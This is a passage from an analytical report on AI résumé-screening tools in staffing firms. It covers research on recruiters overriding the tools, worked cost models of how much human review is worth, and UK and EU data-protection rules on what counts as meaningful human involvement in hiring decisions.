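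A single exception doesn't reveal the manager's reasons. She may have learned in the interview that the yellow applicant was excellent, or she may just have liked him. To separate the two, Hoffman and colleagues assume that a manager chooses the applicants with the highest expected value of

*U* = (1 − *k*)*a* + *kb*

where *a* is how good the worker will be for the firm and *b* is anything else that appeals to the manager, including a mistaken impression. The weight *k* is zero for a manager who cares only about quality and judges it without bias. Managers also have some private information about *a*, which can be good or poor. In this model, better private information leads to more exceptions, and so does a higher *k*. But exceptions based on information produce better hires, while those that come from a high *k* produce worse ones. If managers mostly overrule the test because they know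 something, the ones who do it most should have the best hires.

Managers who made more exceptions had worse hires. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, an exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with hires who stayed about 6% less time. Some applicants whom a manager had passed over were hired in a later month, so their stays could be compared directly with those of the people chosen ahead of them. Greens passed over for a red stayed about 14% longer than the red did, and yellows about 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed 4% longer, but that difference was too small to be sure of. Managers didn't seem to be accepting shorter stays in return for faster workers, because where the firms recorded output per hour, exceptions didn't raise it by any sizeable amount.

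The study wasn't an experiment, and its data didn't include job offers. A manager who hired a yellow applicant because every green one had turned her down would therefore look as if she had ignored the test. The result still held in applicant pools with at least as many greens as jobs, where this was less likely. Hoffman and colleagues also say that private knowledge may be worth more in skilled jobs, and that some managers may have overruled the test for good reasons.

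For a staffing firm, this is the strongest evidence against putting screened-out candidates forward. A recruiter who submits someone the tool ranked 40th instead of someone it ranked third is making the same kind of exception. But the company that developed the test built it by matching applicants' answers to how workers later performed. Recruiters have less reason to defer to a fit score that measures how closely a résumé resembles a job advertisement.

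### The candidates human screeners had turned down

Only one of the four studies, *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020), tests software that screens résumés. A large company trained an algorithm on four years of applications for software engineering jobs to predict which applicants would get an offer. Over about a year, it scored roughly 40,000 new applicants and flagged around 800 who had at least a 10% chance of an offer. A random half of the 800 got an interview automatically. The other half went to the company's experienced human screeners, as did everyone the algorithm hadn't flagged. Neither the screeners nor the interviewers knew about the experiment.

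The human screeners chose to interview about 50 of every 100 flagged candidates they received. In the automatic group about 80 of every 100 had an interview, and the rest withdrew. The difference of 30 represents people whom the algorithm liked and a human would have rejected. Since nobody can point to them individually, Cowgill works out their pass rate from the two groups:

pass rate = (extra candidates who passed) / (extra candidates interviewed)

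It came to 37%, or about 11 of the 30. Those candidates were 14% more likely to pass the interviews and get an offer than candidates approved by both the algorithm and the screeners. They accepted 87% of their offers. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive on measures that included lines of code, which Cowgill calls rudimentary. The gains came mostly from people with unconventional backgrounds, such as those without an elite college degree or a referral.

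Combining the two judgments didn't help. When Cowgill used both to predict interview performance, nearly all the weight went to the algorithm, and he found no group of candidates for whom the humans did better. The screeners had the same résumés and could also look up an unfamiliar college or browse the company's records of past applicants. (The 2020 paper is an unfinished draft, with blanks where some of the comparisons should be, so its exact figures deserve some caution.)

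This result doesn't support automatic rejection, because the algorithm could only add people to the interview list. A human still reviewed anyone it didn't flag, whereas no human would review the 285 applicants rejected by a tool that keeps 15 of 300. The company also made an offer to everyone who passed, so adding a candidate didn't take a place from anyone else. At a staffing firm that can submit only three candidates, an extra candidate would take someone else's place.

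Cowgill's explanation of how the algorithm outperformed the recruiters it learned from also suggests that human review could help it keep learning. In his model, recruiters are biased but inconsistent. They occasionally interview someone of a kind they usually reject, that person does well, and the algorithm learns from the result. If recruiters are consistently biased, the algorithm copies their bias. A tool that makes every decision the same way stops producing these exceptions. A recruiter who sometimes submits a low-scoring candidate would produce them again, provided that the client reports how the person did.

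### The case against letting recruiters override

Together, the older studies make a strong argument against routine review. A recruiter who rereads a résumé has the same facts as the tool, but she is less consistent and brings her own preferences. If the tool is right about 80% of candidates and she overrides it without knowing anything more about them, she will be wrong four times out of five. To do better, she has to be good at spotting which recommendations are mistaken. The managers in Hoffman and colleagues' data weren't, and Dell'Acqua's recruiters don't seem to have been either. Reviewing every candidate also gives a recruiter more chances to overturn a correct recommendation. On this view, a firm should improve its tool, follow it, and limit how often anyone may override it. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that firms consider such a limit.

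The argument is sound for a tool that has been shown to predict real outcomes. Both older studies used such a tool, built for one kind of job from a large record of past results. A staffing firm may fill forty kinds of jobs for forty clients, often without hearing how its candidates turned out, so it usually can't say whether its tool is right 80% of the time or 55%. If the figure is 55%, a recruiter needs only a little more information than the tool uses for her overrides to improve the results. At micro1, recruiters who departed from the résumé score did better than those who had only that score to go on.

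How the recruiter uses her discretion also matters. The managers who did badly were choosing one person over another, whereas the gains in Cowgill's experiment came from interviewing candidates on whom the tool and the human screener disagreed. As long as there is room for another candidate, it is safer to let either the tool or the recruiter put someone forward than to let either one reject a candidate alone.

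### What a recruiter should know before she overrides

The usual reply is that recruiters know things the tool doesn't, such as what the client really wants or whether the candidate is still available. The four studies don't contradict this, but their evidence is much stronger for some kinds of knowledge than for others.

Evidence of skill has the best support. Recruiters at micro1 learned things from a coding task or job-specific questions that they couldn't learn from the résumé, and their finalists did better as a result. An AI gathered that evidence, but a recruiter can gather similar evidence, if less consistently, by asking a warehouse applicant how he would load a trailer. She should give his answer more weight than a difference of a few points in fit score.

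Availability matters because so many placements fail over it. At PSG, 31% of the people who accepted an offer after an interview with a recruiter never started the job. Some failed the client's checks, but others missed some or all of their training. No study tested overrides based on availability, but a candidate who has just taken another job clearly shouldn't go to the client. AI can check availability too. The AI agent also asked about location and working hours, and fewer of its candidates failed to start.

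The client's unstated needs are harder to assess, and none of the four studies measures them. A recruiter may have useful private information, such as that the last two people in a job left because the supervisor changed their shifts at short notice, and so prefer someone who doesn't mind. But a sense that "this client wouldn't take to him" can also reflect the recruiter's own preference or the client's discriminatory one, and the recruiter may feel no difference. One test is whether the recruiter could write the need down as a requirement and apply it to every candidate. If not, it probably belongs with *b* in the model of Hoffman and colleagues, among the things that make hires worse.

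A general impression from the résumé has the worst record, since Cowgill's screeners relied on roughly that. But a recruiter can still add new information from the résumé when the software missed a fact, such as a job its parser skipped.

For the 285 screened-out applicants, a recruiter normally has only the résumé, so she has few good grounds to override the tool unless it misread something. If she thinks one of them may be suitable, the evidence favours phoning that person to ask about the work before she decides.

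## How much review is worth its cost?

Recruiters spend time looking for applicants worth phoning among those the tool screened out, and checking the ones it passed. Whether this review saves the firm as much time as it takes depends on how many applicants are suitable, how often the tool and the recruiter are wrong, and how long a résumé takes to read. Nobody seems to have measured all of these together in a staffing firm, so a worked example has to rely on assumptions.

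Suppose 300 people apply for a job and 30 of them are suitable. The tool passes 80% of the suitable applicants (24) and 10% of the unsuitable ones (27), so 47% of the 51 who pass are suitable. (The tool in the earlier example was stricter and passed only 15.) The firm submits five people to the client. The recruiter takes six minutes to read a résumé and approves 85% of suitable candidates and 20% of unsuitable ones.

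Filatova, Zelenchuk and Filatov (2025) tested a tool similar to the assumed one on 64 applicants for a programming job in *AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process*. It passed 16 of the 21 people an experienced recruiter would have put forward (76%) and two of the other 43 (5%). But they built the tool themselves, and one recruiter's opinion is a weak measure of who was suitable. The assumed recruiter may also be too accurate, since Dell'Acqua's recruiters were right about 72% of applicants without a tool.

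### What an hour of reading buys

Without review, five people drawn at random from the 51 include 2.4 suitable ones on average. If the recruiter reads résumés until she has approved five, she gets through about ten in an hour, and 4.0 of her five are suitable. (If she were right only 72% of the time about both kinds of candidate, the figure would be 3.5.)

The general formulas are short. Let *q* be the share of applicants who are suitable, and let the tool pass a share *h* of the suitable and *f* of the unsuitable. The share of passed candidates who are suitable is

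*p* = *qh* / [*qh* + (1 − *q*)*f*]

If the recruiter approves a share *s* of the suitable candidates and *u* of the unsuitable ones, she approves a share *r* of everyone she reads, and a share *p*′ of those she approves are suitable:

*r* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*u*

*p*′ = *ps* / *r*

With *t* hours per résumé, approving *n* people takes about *nt* / *r* hours.

Over-reliance on the tool raises both *s* and *u*. If the recruiter accepts the tool's recommendation without checking it in a share *a* of cases, she approves *a* + (1 − *a*)*s* of the suitable candidates and *a* + (1 − *a*)*u* of the unsuitable ones. When *a* is a half, only 58% of the people she submits are suitable, or 2.9 out of five.

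| Option | Hours of reading | Suitable people among the five |
|---|---|---|
| No tool, recruiter reads until she has approved five | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Tool, no review | 0 | 2.4 |
| Tool, recruiter accepts half the verdicts unread | 0.3 | 2.9 |
| Tool, recruiter reads until she has approved five | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Tool, recruiter reads all 51 passed candidates | 5.1 | 4.0 |
| Recruiter reads all 300 and draws five from everyone she approves | 30.0 | 1.6 |

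Reading all 51 résumés takes five times as long as stopping at five approvals and gives the same result, unless the recruiter can tell which of the 26 people she approves are best. She may well be able to, but that gain would come from ranking them, which the example doesn't include.

Each hour she spends reading adds *p*(1 − *p*)(*s* − *u*) / *t* suitable people to the submission, or 1.6 here. This rate doesn't depend on *a*, so over-reliance doesn't make the recruiter's reading less effective. She stops after 20 minutes because she has accepted the other candidates unread. The formula also helps in deciding when to skip the review. An hour adds most when about half the passed candidates are suitable. If 90% are, it adds only 0.6, because there are few mistakes left to catch.

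### Reading the 249

The tool has screened out 249 people, six of whom are suitable. Reading all their résumés takes 24.9 hours. The recruiter would approve about five of the six, so she spends 4.9 hours for each suitable person she finds. Filatova and colleagues' formula for screening time per suitable candidate, *t* / (*qR*), gives the same answer if *t* is the reading time per résumé (six minutes), *q* is the share of suitable people in the pile (2.4%) and *R* is the share of suitable people she recognises (85%).

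She would also approve 49 of the 243 unsuitable people. Only 9% of those she approves from this pile would be suitable, a far smaller share than among the unreviewed candidates who passed. If she treats her approvals from both piles alike, the submission gets worse than it would be with no review (last row of the table). To avoid this, she has to phone the 54 people she approved from this pile, which adds about 13 hours at 15 minutes a call.

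Reviewers can read fewer résumés by continuing down the tool's ranking and stopping when good candidates become rare. Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritize, Don't Decide*, audited a tool that ranks academic CVs but rejects nobody. When 10% of the CVs were relevant, a reader following the tool's order would have found 95% of the relevant ones in the first 16% of the pile. At that rate, a reviewer with 300 applicants would find 28 or 29 of the 30 suitable people by reading 48 résumés, compared with 51 in the example.

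That is probably the best a firm could hope for, because the CVs were synthetic and written for one assistant professor job, where publications are easy to count. In the first version of the test, the strongest candidates also had the longest CVs. Nobody measured how long reading took. Mohammadi and colleagues also found that reading the CVs a model is unsure about can be a poor way to find relevant candidates. In a simulation where half the CVs were relevant, picking the ones the model was least sure about turned up 22 relevant CVs in 120, compared with about 60 when picking at random.

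A firm that is mainly worried about bias can look for it directly. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) ranked decisions by how much bias seemed to have affected each one. Reviewing the top 5% found 55% of the candidates harmed by bias, compared with 6% for a random selection. In the example, 5% of the screened-out pile is about 12 résumés, or 75 minutes of reading. But this method wouldn't find a candidate whose last job the parser missed for reasons unrelated to her demographic group.

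### The break-even point

Review pays the firm when

*F*(*P*₁ − *P*₀) + *B*(*U*₀ − *U*₁) > *WH*

where *F* is the placement fee, *P*₀ and *P*₁ are the chances of a placement without and with review, *B* is the cost to the firm of one unsuitable submission, *U*₀ and *U*₁ are the numbers of unsuitable people submitted, *W* is the cost of a recruiter's hour, and *H* is the number of hours.

Human resources specialists, a category that includes recruiters, earn a median of $58,650 a year in the US employment services industry, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That is about $28 an hour, or perhaps $40 with benefits and overheads. A 2021 Staffing Industry Analysts survey of North American staffing firms found that the most common fee for a permanent placement was 20% of salary. Pin, which sells recruiting software, still gives a range of 15% to 25%. On the US median salary of $49,500,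 a 20% fee is $9,900. Firms usually work on contingency, so they are paid only if they make the placement.

If the client is filling one job and each suitable person submitted has a one in five chance of taking it, the chance of a placement is 1 − (1 − 0.2*x*)⁵, where *x* is the share of submitted candidates who are suitable. An hour of review costs $40 and raises that chance from 39% to 58%, which adds about $1,850 in expected fees. With the over-reliant review, the chance is 46%.

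The hour of review costs more than the recruiter's pay if she could have spent it on other orders. A recruiter who makes two such placements a month brings in about $114 for every hour she works. At that rate, the review still pays for itself if it raises the chance of a placement by at least 1.2 percentage points.

Six minutes may also be too short. The experienced recruiter in Filatova and colleagues' study handled 1.07 candidates an hour, including contacting them and checking public information about them. At that pace, reviewing ten candidates would take more than nine hours and cost about $1,050 at $114 an hour. Under these assumptions, the review would still be worth more than it cost, but no longer by a wide margin.

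There doesn't seem to be a published figure for *B*, the cost of a bad submission, which would include the client's wasted interview and some loss of the client's trust. The example works without one. The review removes 1.6 unsuitable people from the submission, so it covers the recruiter's wages if each of them would have cost the firm more than $25, even if the review has no effect on the fee.

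Reading the screened-out résumés costs about $1,000 in wages, or $2,850 at the higher rate, before any phone calls. To recover that cost, it would have to raise the chance of a placement by 10 to 29 percentage points. It can't do that here, because the recruiter would already approve about 20 suitable people from the résumés the AI passed and can submit only five.

### Scarce skills and temporary work

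Suppose instead that only 40 people apply for a specialist job paying $120,000 and four of them are suitable. The tool passes about seven people, three of them suitable, and the recruiter approves three or four, which leaves room in the submission for more. Reading the 33 screened-out résumés and phoning the seven of those applicants she likes takes about five hours. If the calls show who is suitable, this raises the chance of a placement from 44% to 53%. With a $24,000 fee, the expected gain is about $2,000. The time costs $200 in wages, or $1,400 if the recruiter would otherwise make two placements of this size a month, so reading all the screened-out résumés is in the firm's own interest.

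In temporary work, more of the applicants can usually do the job, and the firm earns an hourly margin instead of a fee. Upwork's *How Much Do Staffing Agencies Charge for Fees in 2026?* describes the markup on the worker's pay. The margin is smaller than the markup, which also has to cover payroll taxes, insurance and benefits, as a staffing firm explains in *What Bay Area Staffing Actually Costs in 2026*, on SHRM's vendor directory. Suppose the firm keeps $2 for each hour worked after those costs, a client wants forty warehouse workers, and half of the 300 applicants could do the work.

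The tool then passes 135 people, 89% of them suitable, so an unreviewed group of forty includes about 36 suitable workers. If the recruiter reviews candidates until she has approved forty, the group includes 39 suitable workers. The review takes her five hours and costs about $62 for each extra suitable worker. The firm recovers that cost if a suitable worker stays about four days longer than an unsuitable one. If suitability depends mainly on a licence and the right shift, and checking those takes one minute per candidate, the cost falls to about $10 for each extra suitable worker.

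Reviewing the screened-out résumés is also more worthwhile in this case. Of the 165 rejected candidates, 30 are suitable, so the recruiter finds one for every 40 minutes of reading instead of every five hours. A firm with 135 candidates who passed the screen for forty places doesn't need them, but a firm that is short of workers should review the rejected résumés before it pays for another advertisement.

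### When a rival may submit first

Any review before submission gives other agencies time to submit first. In the main example, an hour of review is worth it unless the delay cuts the chance of a placement by about a third, from 58% back to 39%. A drop that large seems unlikely for most orders, because even the fastest-growing firms in Bullhorn's survey mostly take several days to place someone. It is more plausible when the client takes the first acceptable person or when several agencies have the same candidate.

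*Automated Candidate Screening*, a guide from Alex, a company that sells AI interviews to staffing firms, claims that faster interviews let a firm win jobs before its rivals respond. It doesn't estimate the cost of an hour's delay, and there seem to be no independent estimates either. A firm could make its own estimate by checking its records for how often it wins orders when it submits candidates sooner rather than later. But easy orders probably get both faster submissions and more placements, so this comparison could overstate the cost of delay.

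The recruiter can avoid most of the delay by submitting people one at a time. She approves about half the passed candidates she reads, so she can send the first person to the client after about 12 minutes. In the example, reading all 51 before sending anyone would delay the submission by five hours for no gain. She can read the screened-out résumés after the submission without delaying it, although by then they are more useful for the next job order than for this one.

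### What the candidates lose

Losing the six suitable people the tool dropped costs the firm almost nothing on the main job order, because it has other suitable people to send. But each of the six lost a chance at the job. If the firm has a 58% chance of making the placement and 24 suitable people passed, each of those 24 has about a 2.4% chance, worth roughly $1,200 in expected first-year pay at the median salary. Finding one of the six costs the firm about $300, including the calls.

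If one of the six gets the job, another suitable applicant doesn't, so most of the review's benefit is a fairer distribution of the same chances rather than a $900 gain to society.

The loss is much larger if the tool drops the same person repeatedly. If a parsing error excludes a candidate from 40 similar job orders, she loses about a 62% chance of getting at least one of the jobs. A recruiter can restore all 40 chances by correcting her record once, which also gives the firm another candidate to submit. So reading the rejected résumés is rarely worth the cost for a single order, but it can be reasonable for a firm that fills the same kind of job every week.

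Replacing the reading with an AI interview reduces the firm's cost, but Aka and colleagues conclude that AI interviews "move the cost of screening from firms to applicants", since most of the people invited never finished one. Five months later, 16% of those who dropped out reported a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 21% of those who completed the interview and failed it. The lower figure suggests that some of the dropouts weren't looking as hard and may not have wanted the job much, but it could also mean that some were still looking and had missed an opportunity they needed.

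### Do the tools save as much time as suppliers claim?

The tool saves a recruiter less than an hour. Without it, she would stop reading when she had five people to submit, after about 19 résumés and 1.9 hours. With it, she reviews the tool's list until she has approved five people, which takes one hour. The main benefit is that her five include 4.0 suitable people instead of 1.6. A supplier can make the time saving look like 97% by comparing that hour with the 30 hours it would take to read all 300 résumés.

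A saving of about half is consistent with many users' reports. In Bullhorn's 2026 survey, 46% of firms said that AI had cut screening time by half or more. In Bullhorn's results for the UK and Ireland, 37% of recruiters said it had made screening 26% to 50% faster. These are users' own estimates, published by a company that sells the software. Workday, which also sells hiring software, reports that AI cut the time its own recruiters spend screening CVs by 57%.

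Other claims are projections or don't add up. Bullhorn's *Staffing Firms Using AI Are Twice as Likely to Have Increased Revenue* reports that recruiters spend 14.6 hours a week searching for candidates and that full automation "could save" 4.5 of those hours, plus 3.6 hours of screening and administration. Alex's guide claims that manual screening takes each recruiter more than six hours a day and that Alex's platform handles 80% of the repeatable work. That should free about 24 hours a week, but the guide lists the typical saving as six hours.

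The calculation can also leave out the time a recruiter spends checking the output. Filatova and colleagues report 1.70 hours per suitable candidate with their tool and 3.33 with an experienced recruiter. More than an hour of the 1.70 is the software's running time, which costs very little. But the tool is supposed to send its top ten candidates to a recruiter for validation, and their formula doesn't include the time the recruiter spends on this.

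Independent evidence points to smaller savings, though none of it measures screening tools in staffing firms. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked surveys about AI chatbots to Danish employment records. They found no effect on earnings or recorded hours two years after the launch of ChatGPT, and could rule out effects larger than 2%. An earlier version of the study, which covered 25,000 workers in 11 occupations, including HR, found that users saved 3% of their time on average (Fortune, 2025). Recorded hours would miss such savings if recruiters screened faster but spent the saved time on other work.

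Recruiters may be spending any time AI saves them on the phone. StaffingHub cites a report by the American Staffing Association and the software company Prodoscore in which call time reached 286 minutes per recruiter per week in early 2026, double the level two years earlier. AI use also rose over that period, but that doesn't show that AI freed the time, since recruiters also make more calls when jobs are hard to fill.

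Some of the saving probably also goes on dealing with applicants' use of AI. In Robert Half's survey, 84% of HR leaders said their teams had heavier workloads, and 42% said they were spending more time reviewing applications. Surati and colleagues found that recruiters reported marginal gains, and they also point to turnover among poorly matched hires as a cost that comes after screening.

For a recruiter who works 40 hours a week, a 3% saving is 72 minutes, enough for one review like the one in the main example. Alex claims a saving of six hours, which would be enough for six such reviews or for reading about a quarter of one screened-out pile.

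## When does UK and EU law count a recruiter's review as a human decision?

Reading the screened-out résumés seldom pays for itself on a single job order, but British and European law may give a staffing firm another reason to do it. Data protection law in both places sets extra conditions on decisions that software makes alone. A recruiter's review takes a rejection out of those rules only if she really took part in deciding it. (US law is mostly concerned with whether the results were discriminatory, whoever or whatever produced them.)

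*Recruitment rewired*, which the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published in March 2026, is the most detailed official account of what counts as a human decision. The ICO based it on talks with over 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. It concluded that many of these employers were probably making solely automated decisions, although most believed their tools only supported decisions by their staff.

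The employers had volunteered, and the ICO didn't audit them or look at what happened to candidates, so the report can't show how common the problem is or that any particular employer broke the law. But employers who volunteer to explain themselves to a regulator are probably more careful than most. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals automated rejections entirely.

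Applying a report about employers to staffing firms is a fairly safe inference. The law covers any organisation that uses personal data to make decisions about people, and a recruiter working from a list of fit scores does much the same job as the hiring managers in the report.

### The test in article 22A

Article 22 of the UK GDPR, Britain's version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, used to prohibit solely automated decisions with significant effects, with a few exceptions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the new articles as more permissive and "safeguard-led".

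The new articles apply when an organisation makes a decision about a person, the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, and no human was meaningfully involved. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), part of its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), gives automated e-recruiting as an example of a significant effect. A staffing firm that wants to stay outside the articles will therefore usually have to show that someone was meaningfully involved.

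Under article 22A of the UK GDPR, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The ICO's chapter on this test, *Meaningful human involvement*, looks at whether a person can genuinely influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. If a recruiter applies the software's result without considering whether it is right, the decision is solely automated even though she submitted it.

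The draft guidance adds that the reviewer should understand the system's logic and limitations and consider the information behind the result every time she makes a decision about a person. The firm should also record how she was involved. A recruiter who sees only a fit score, with no résumé and no reasons, could hardly meet these criteria because she has nothing to judge the score by.

### The manager who glances at the reds

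The ICO gives the example of a tool that asks candidates questions and grades them red, amber or green. The hiring manager can see every grade and answer, and he has been trained to review all the scores. In practice he concentrates on the greens, may review some ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated decisions. A firm therefore can't meet the test just by giving recruiters access to low-scoring applications and instructions to review them.

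In a contrasting example, a tool ranks candidates on their answers to interview questions. A recruiter reviews all the scores, profiles and answers to assess the tool's recommendations, and can also consult the CVs. She then decides whether to advance or reject each candidate. This is meaningful human involvement, so the rules on automated decisions don't apply.

Much ordinary reviewing falls between these two examples, and the ICO doesn't set a minimum time. A recruiter might spend 20 seconds on each low-scoring résumé and agree with the tool every time. Dell'Acqua's recruiters took about that long when they had no tool to follow, so a short look can involve real judgement, but the recruiter's firm would find it hard to prove that it did. Similarly, the employers in the report couldn't consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on scores when there were many applications.

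The test is hard to meet for a staffing firm whose tool keeps 15 of 300 applicants. If the recruiter reads only the 15, the 285 rejections are automated, even if she approves them all with one click. If she reads a sample of 30 rejected applications, she is involved in those decisions but not in the other 255. The draft guidance states that ad hoc spot checks aren't sufficient, because some decisions go unchecked. A sample may still be the best way to find out whether the tool is rejecting good applicants.

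Some tools reject nobody but rank some candidates so low that no one opens their résumés. Legally, this is probably no different from rejecting them. The ICO defines a decision broadly, as a conclusion or outcome reached after analysis that may influence what someone does next, and its criticism of employers includes cases where managers didn't intervene on low scorers at all.

### Setting the criteria doesn't count

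Hiring managers and psychologists often help design a screening model and choose its weights. The ICO doesn't count this as meaningful involvement in the scores, because it happens before the tool assesses any real candidate and can't change a specific result. The World Employment Confederation's principle of "human in command" requires less than UK law does, at least if a firm reads it as control over the tool's settings.

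Simple yes-or-no questions are an exception. The ICO's *Key findings* describes "kill questions" that automatically remove applicants who lack the right to work in the UK or a required qualification. The software applies a fixed rule that a person has already set and doesn't evaluate anyone, so the ICO doesn't consider the outcome a "decision". A staffing firm could therefore reject everyone who answers "no" to a question about a forklift licence without involving a recruiter or offering the safeguards for automated decisions.

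This makes sense for the right to work, but it means that the crudest filters get the lightest treatment. If a recruiter turns a client's passing preference into a yes-or-no requirement, the rule may exclude more suitable people than a fit score would, and none of them gets the safeguards. (Discrimination law still applies to the rule.)

The exception will also be hard to apply to many of the tools staffing firms use. If an applicant tells Adecco's prescreening agent that she isn't available immediately and the software rejects her for that, it seems to be applying a fixed rule. If a language model uses her résumé to classify her as lacking warehouse experience, it has evaluated her information, and the result is probably a decision. Software that combines several yes-or-no answers into a score and ranks people by that score seems closer to the second case, but the ICO doesn't discuss this.

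Under the ICO's timing rule, the recruiter must also review the decision before the firm applies it to the candidate, while she can still change it. A firm that avoids delay by reading the rejected résumés after its first submission may therefore be too late. The recruiter still has some influence over the outcome while the client would take another candidate, but none once the job is filled. The ICO hasn't applied this rule to submissions, so applying it here is an inference.

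### The other option is to automate openly

The ICO lets employers either involve a person meaningfully in each decision about a candidate or leave the decision to software if they provide the safeguards in article 22C. Those safeguards are information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention, and a way to contest the result. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), which introduces the draft guidance, covers both tools from outside vendors and those a firm builds itself.

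Unlike the human involvement in article 22A, human intervention under article 22C comes after the decision, and the firm has to provide it only for candidates who use their right to it. If ten of the 285 rejected applicants ask for it, reconsidering their résumés takes the recruiter about an hour at six minutes each. For large numbers of applicants, automation with safeguards therefore takes much less recruiter time than involving a recruiter in every decision. But the firm also has to tell people that software made the decision, and some firms may find that harder to accept than the extra reading.

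Few of the employers in the report had put safeguards for automated decisions in place, because they didn't think they were making any. Most of the privacy information the ICO reviewed wasn't specific enough, and some employers only referred candidates to another company's policy. Many did have ordinary procedures for contesting a hiring decision and getting a person to step in, which the ICO considers a good basis to build on.

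The safeguards are hard to apply to people in a staffing firm's database who never applied for the job and don't know that anyone considered them. Not being sent one text message about a job may not affect someone significantly, but missing dozens of suitable jobs could well do so. When similar decisions affect some people significantly and others hardly at all, the draft guidance advises organisations to give everyone the safeguards unless they can confidently tell the two groups apart.

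The law also restricts automated decisions based even partly on special category data, such as health, ethnic origin or trade union membership. To make such a decision, a firm would need the person's explicit consent, or a contract or legal requirement combined with a substantial public interest condition. Résumés often contain this kind of data, for example an illness that explains a gap in employment, or a post as a union representative. If a language model scores the whole text, the firm may be unable to show that these details did not affect the result. Removing them before scoring would be safer, though the recruitment report doesn't cover this. Relying on consent instead is doubtful, since the ICO thinks it is unlikely to be an appropriate legal basis for most recruitment.

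### The guidance is still a draft

The ICO (2026) consulted on the draft guidance from 31 March to 29 May. The ICO's *Technology* page lists the final version for "Winter 2026". The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on advertising dated 13 November, still described the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September, with the same powers, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's announcement, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

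The wording of article 22A is settled law, but the ban on spot checks and the treatment of kill questions are the regulator's interpretation, which it could revise or a court could reject. Under article 22D, ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement. A statutory code of practice will carry more weight than the guidance because courts must take it into account, but it isn't expected to take effect until 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*.

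### Article 22 in the EU

The EU's GDPR still has the older, stricter rule. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the organisation generally has to provide safeguards, including human intervention. A British firm can therefore automate rejections if it adds safeguards, but a firm in the EU needs one of the exceptions first.

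National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* warns that a nominal review or routine approval of the system's recommendation is unlikely to count as a human decision. The article discusses a recent fine on an online platform whose system deactivated people's accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings, with no human assessment. This appears to be the €825 million fine on Uber that Rijo (2026) covers in *Explaining automated decision-making*. The decision isn't final, and because no person was involved, it doesn't show how an authority would treat a recruiter who reviews a résumé too quickly.

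Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, issued a formal warning to a company that planned to use a tool to score and rank CVs, according to Mondaq's *AEPD Warns On Use Of AI In Recruitment*. The company called it a support tool and promised that a human would always make the final recruitment decision. The AEPD said that the reviewer must be able to assess the score critically and reach an independent conclusion that the tool hasn't determined in advance. The warning was a preventive step, not a finding that the company broke the law.

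The AEPD didn't consider the company's promise sufficient, and that promise closely resembles the American Staffing Association's rule that the employer must be the final decision-maker. The AEPD's standard may be hard to meet even for reviewers who are trying, since participants in Wilson and colleagues' study were free to disagree with biased recommendations but mostly followed them.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, has chosen automated decisions in recruitment as the topic of its joint enforcement action in 2027. The Board says the action will focus on candidate screening tools, the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, and the related right of access. National authorities can choose whether to take part.

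### SCHUFA and the shortlist

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice rejected an argument by SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. A staffing firm might similarly argue that it never makes the decision, because the client does the hiring.

The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to a refusal. The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted, because the person couldn't use these rights against the agency and the lender usually couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

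The closest parallel to SCHUFA in staffing is an outside platform that scores applicants for a firm. If the firm's recruiters never call anyone who scores below 70, they draw strongly on the score, and under the Court's reasoning the scoring is probably the decision. It is less certain that the platform would be legally responsible for that decision, because SCHUFA calculated scores as its own business, whereas a software vendor often processes applicants' data only on the staffing firm's instructions.

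The SCHUFA judgment fits a staffing firm's shortlist less neatly. SCHUFA passed on a score about the person who was refused, but the client receives nothing about the 285 screened-out applicants that it could draw on. The judgment is hardly needed for these applicants, because the firm's own tool ended their chances, and so the rejection looks like the firm's decision on an ordinary reading of article 22. The judgment makes it even harder for the firm to call its screening mere preparation for the client's choice.

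The three people who reach the client are in a different position because a recruiter has usually spoken to them and chosen them, and the client interviews them, so neither step is solely automated. The comparison with SCHUFA is stronger if the firm forwards an automatic ranking and the client takes the top forty warehouse workers without meeting them. No judgment seems to apply SCHUFA to a staffing firm's shortlist, so all of this is inference. SCHUFA also doesn't bind UK courts, because it came after the UK left the EU, but they may take it into account.

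### Duties under the AI Act

A recruiter's careful review can take a rejection outside article 22, but the EU's AI Act still covers the screening tool. The Act lists software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates among its high-risk uses. National Law Review points out that this classification may apply even where a human formally makes the final decision. The duties for these systems apply from 2 December 2027, postponed from August 2026.

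Article 14 mainly governs how the provider, normally the vendor, designs the system. The design must enable the people who oversee the system to understand its capabilities and limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output when necessary.

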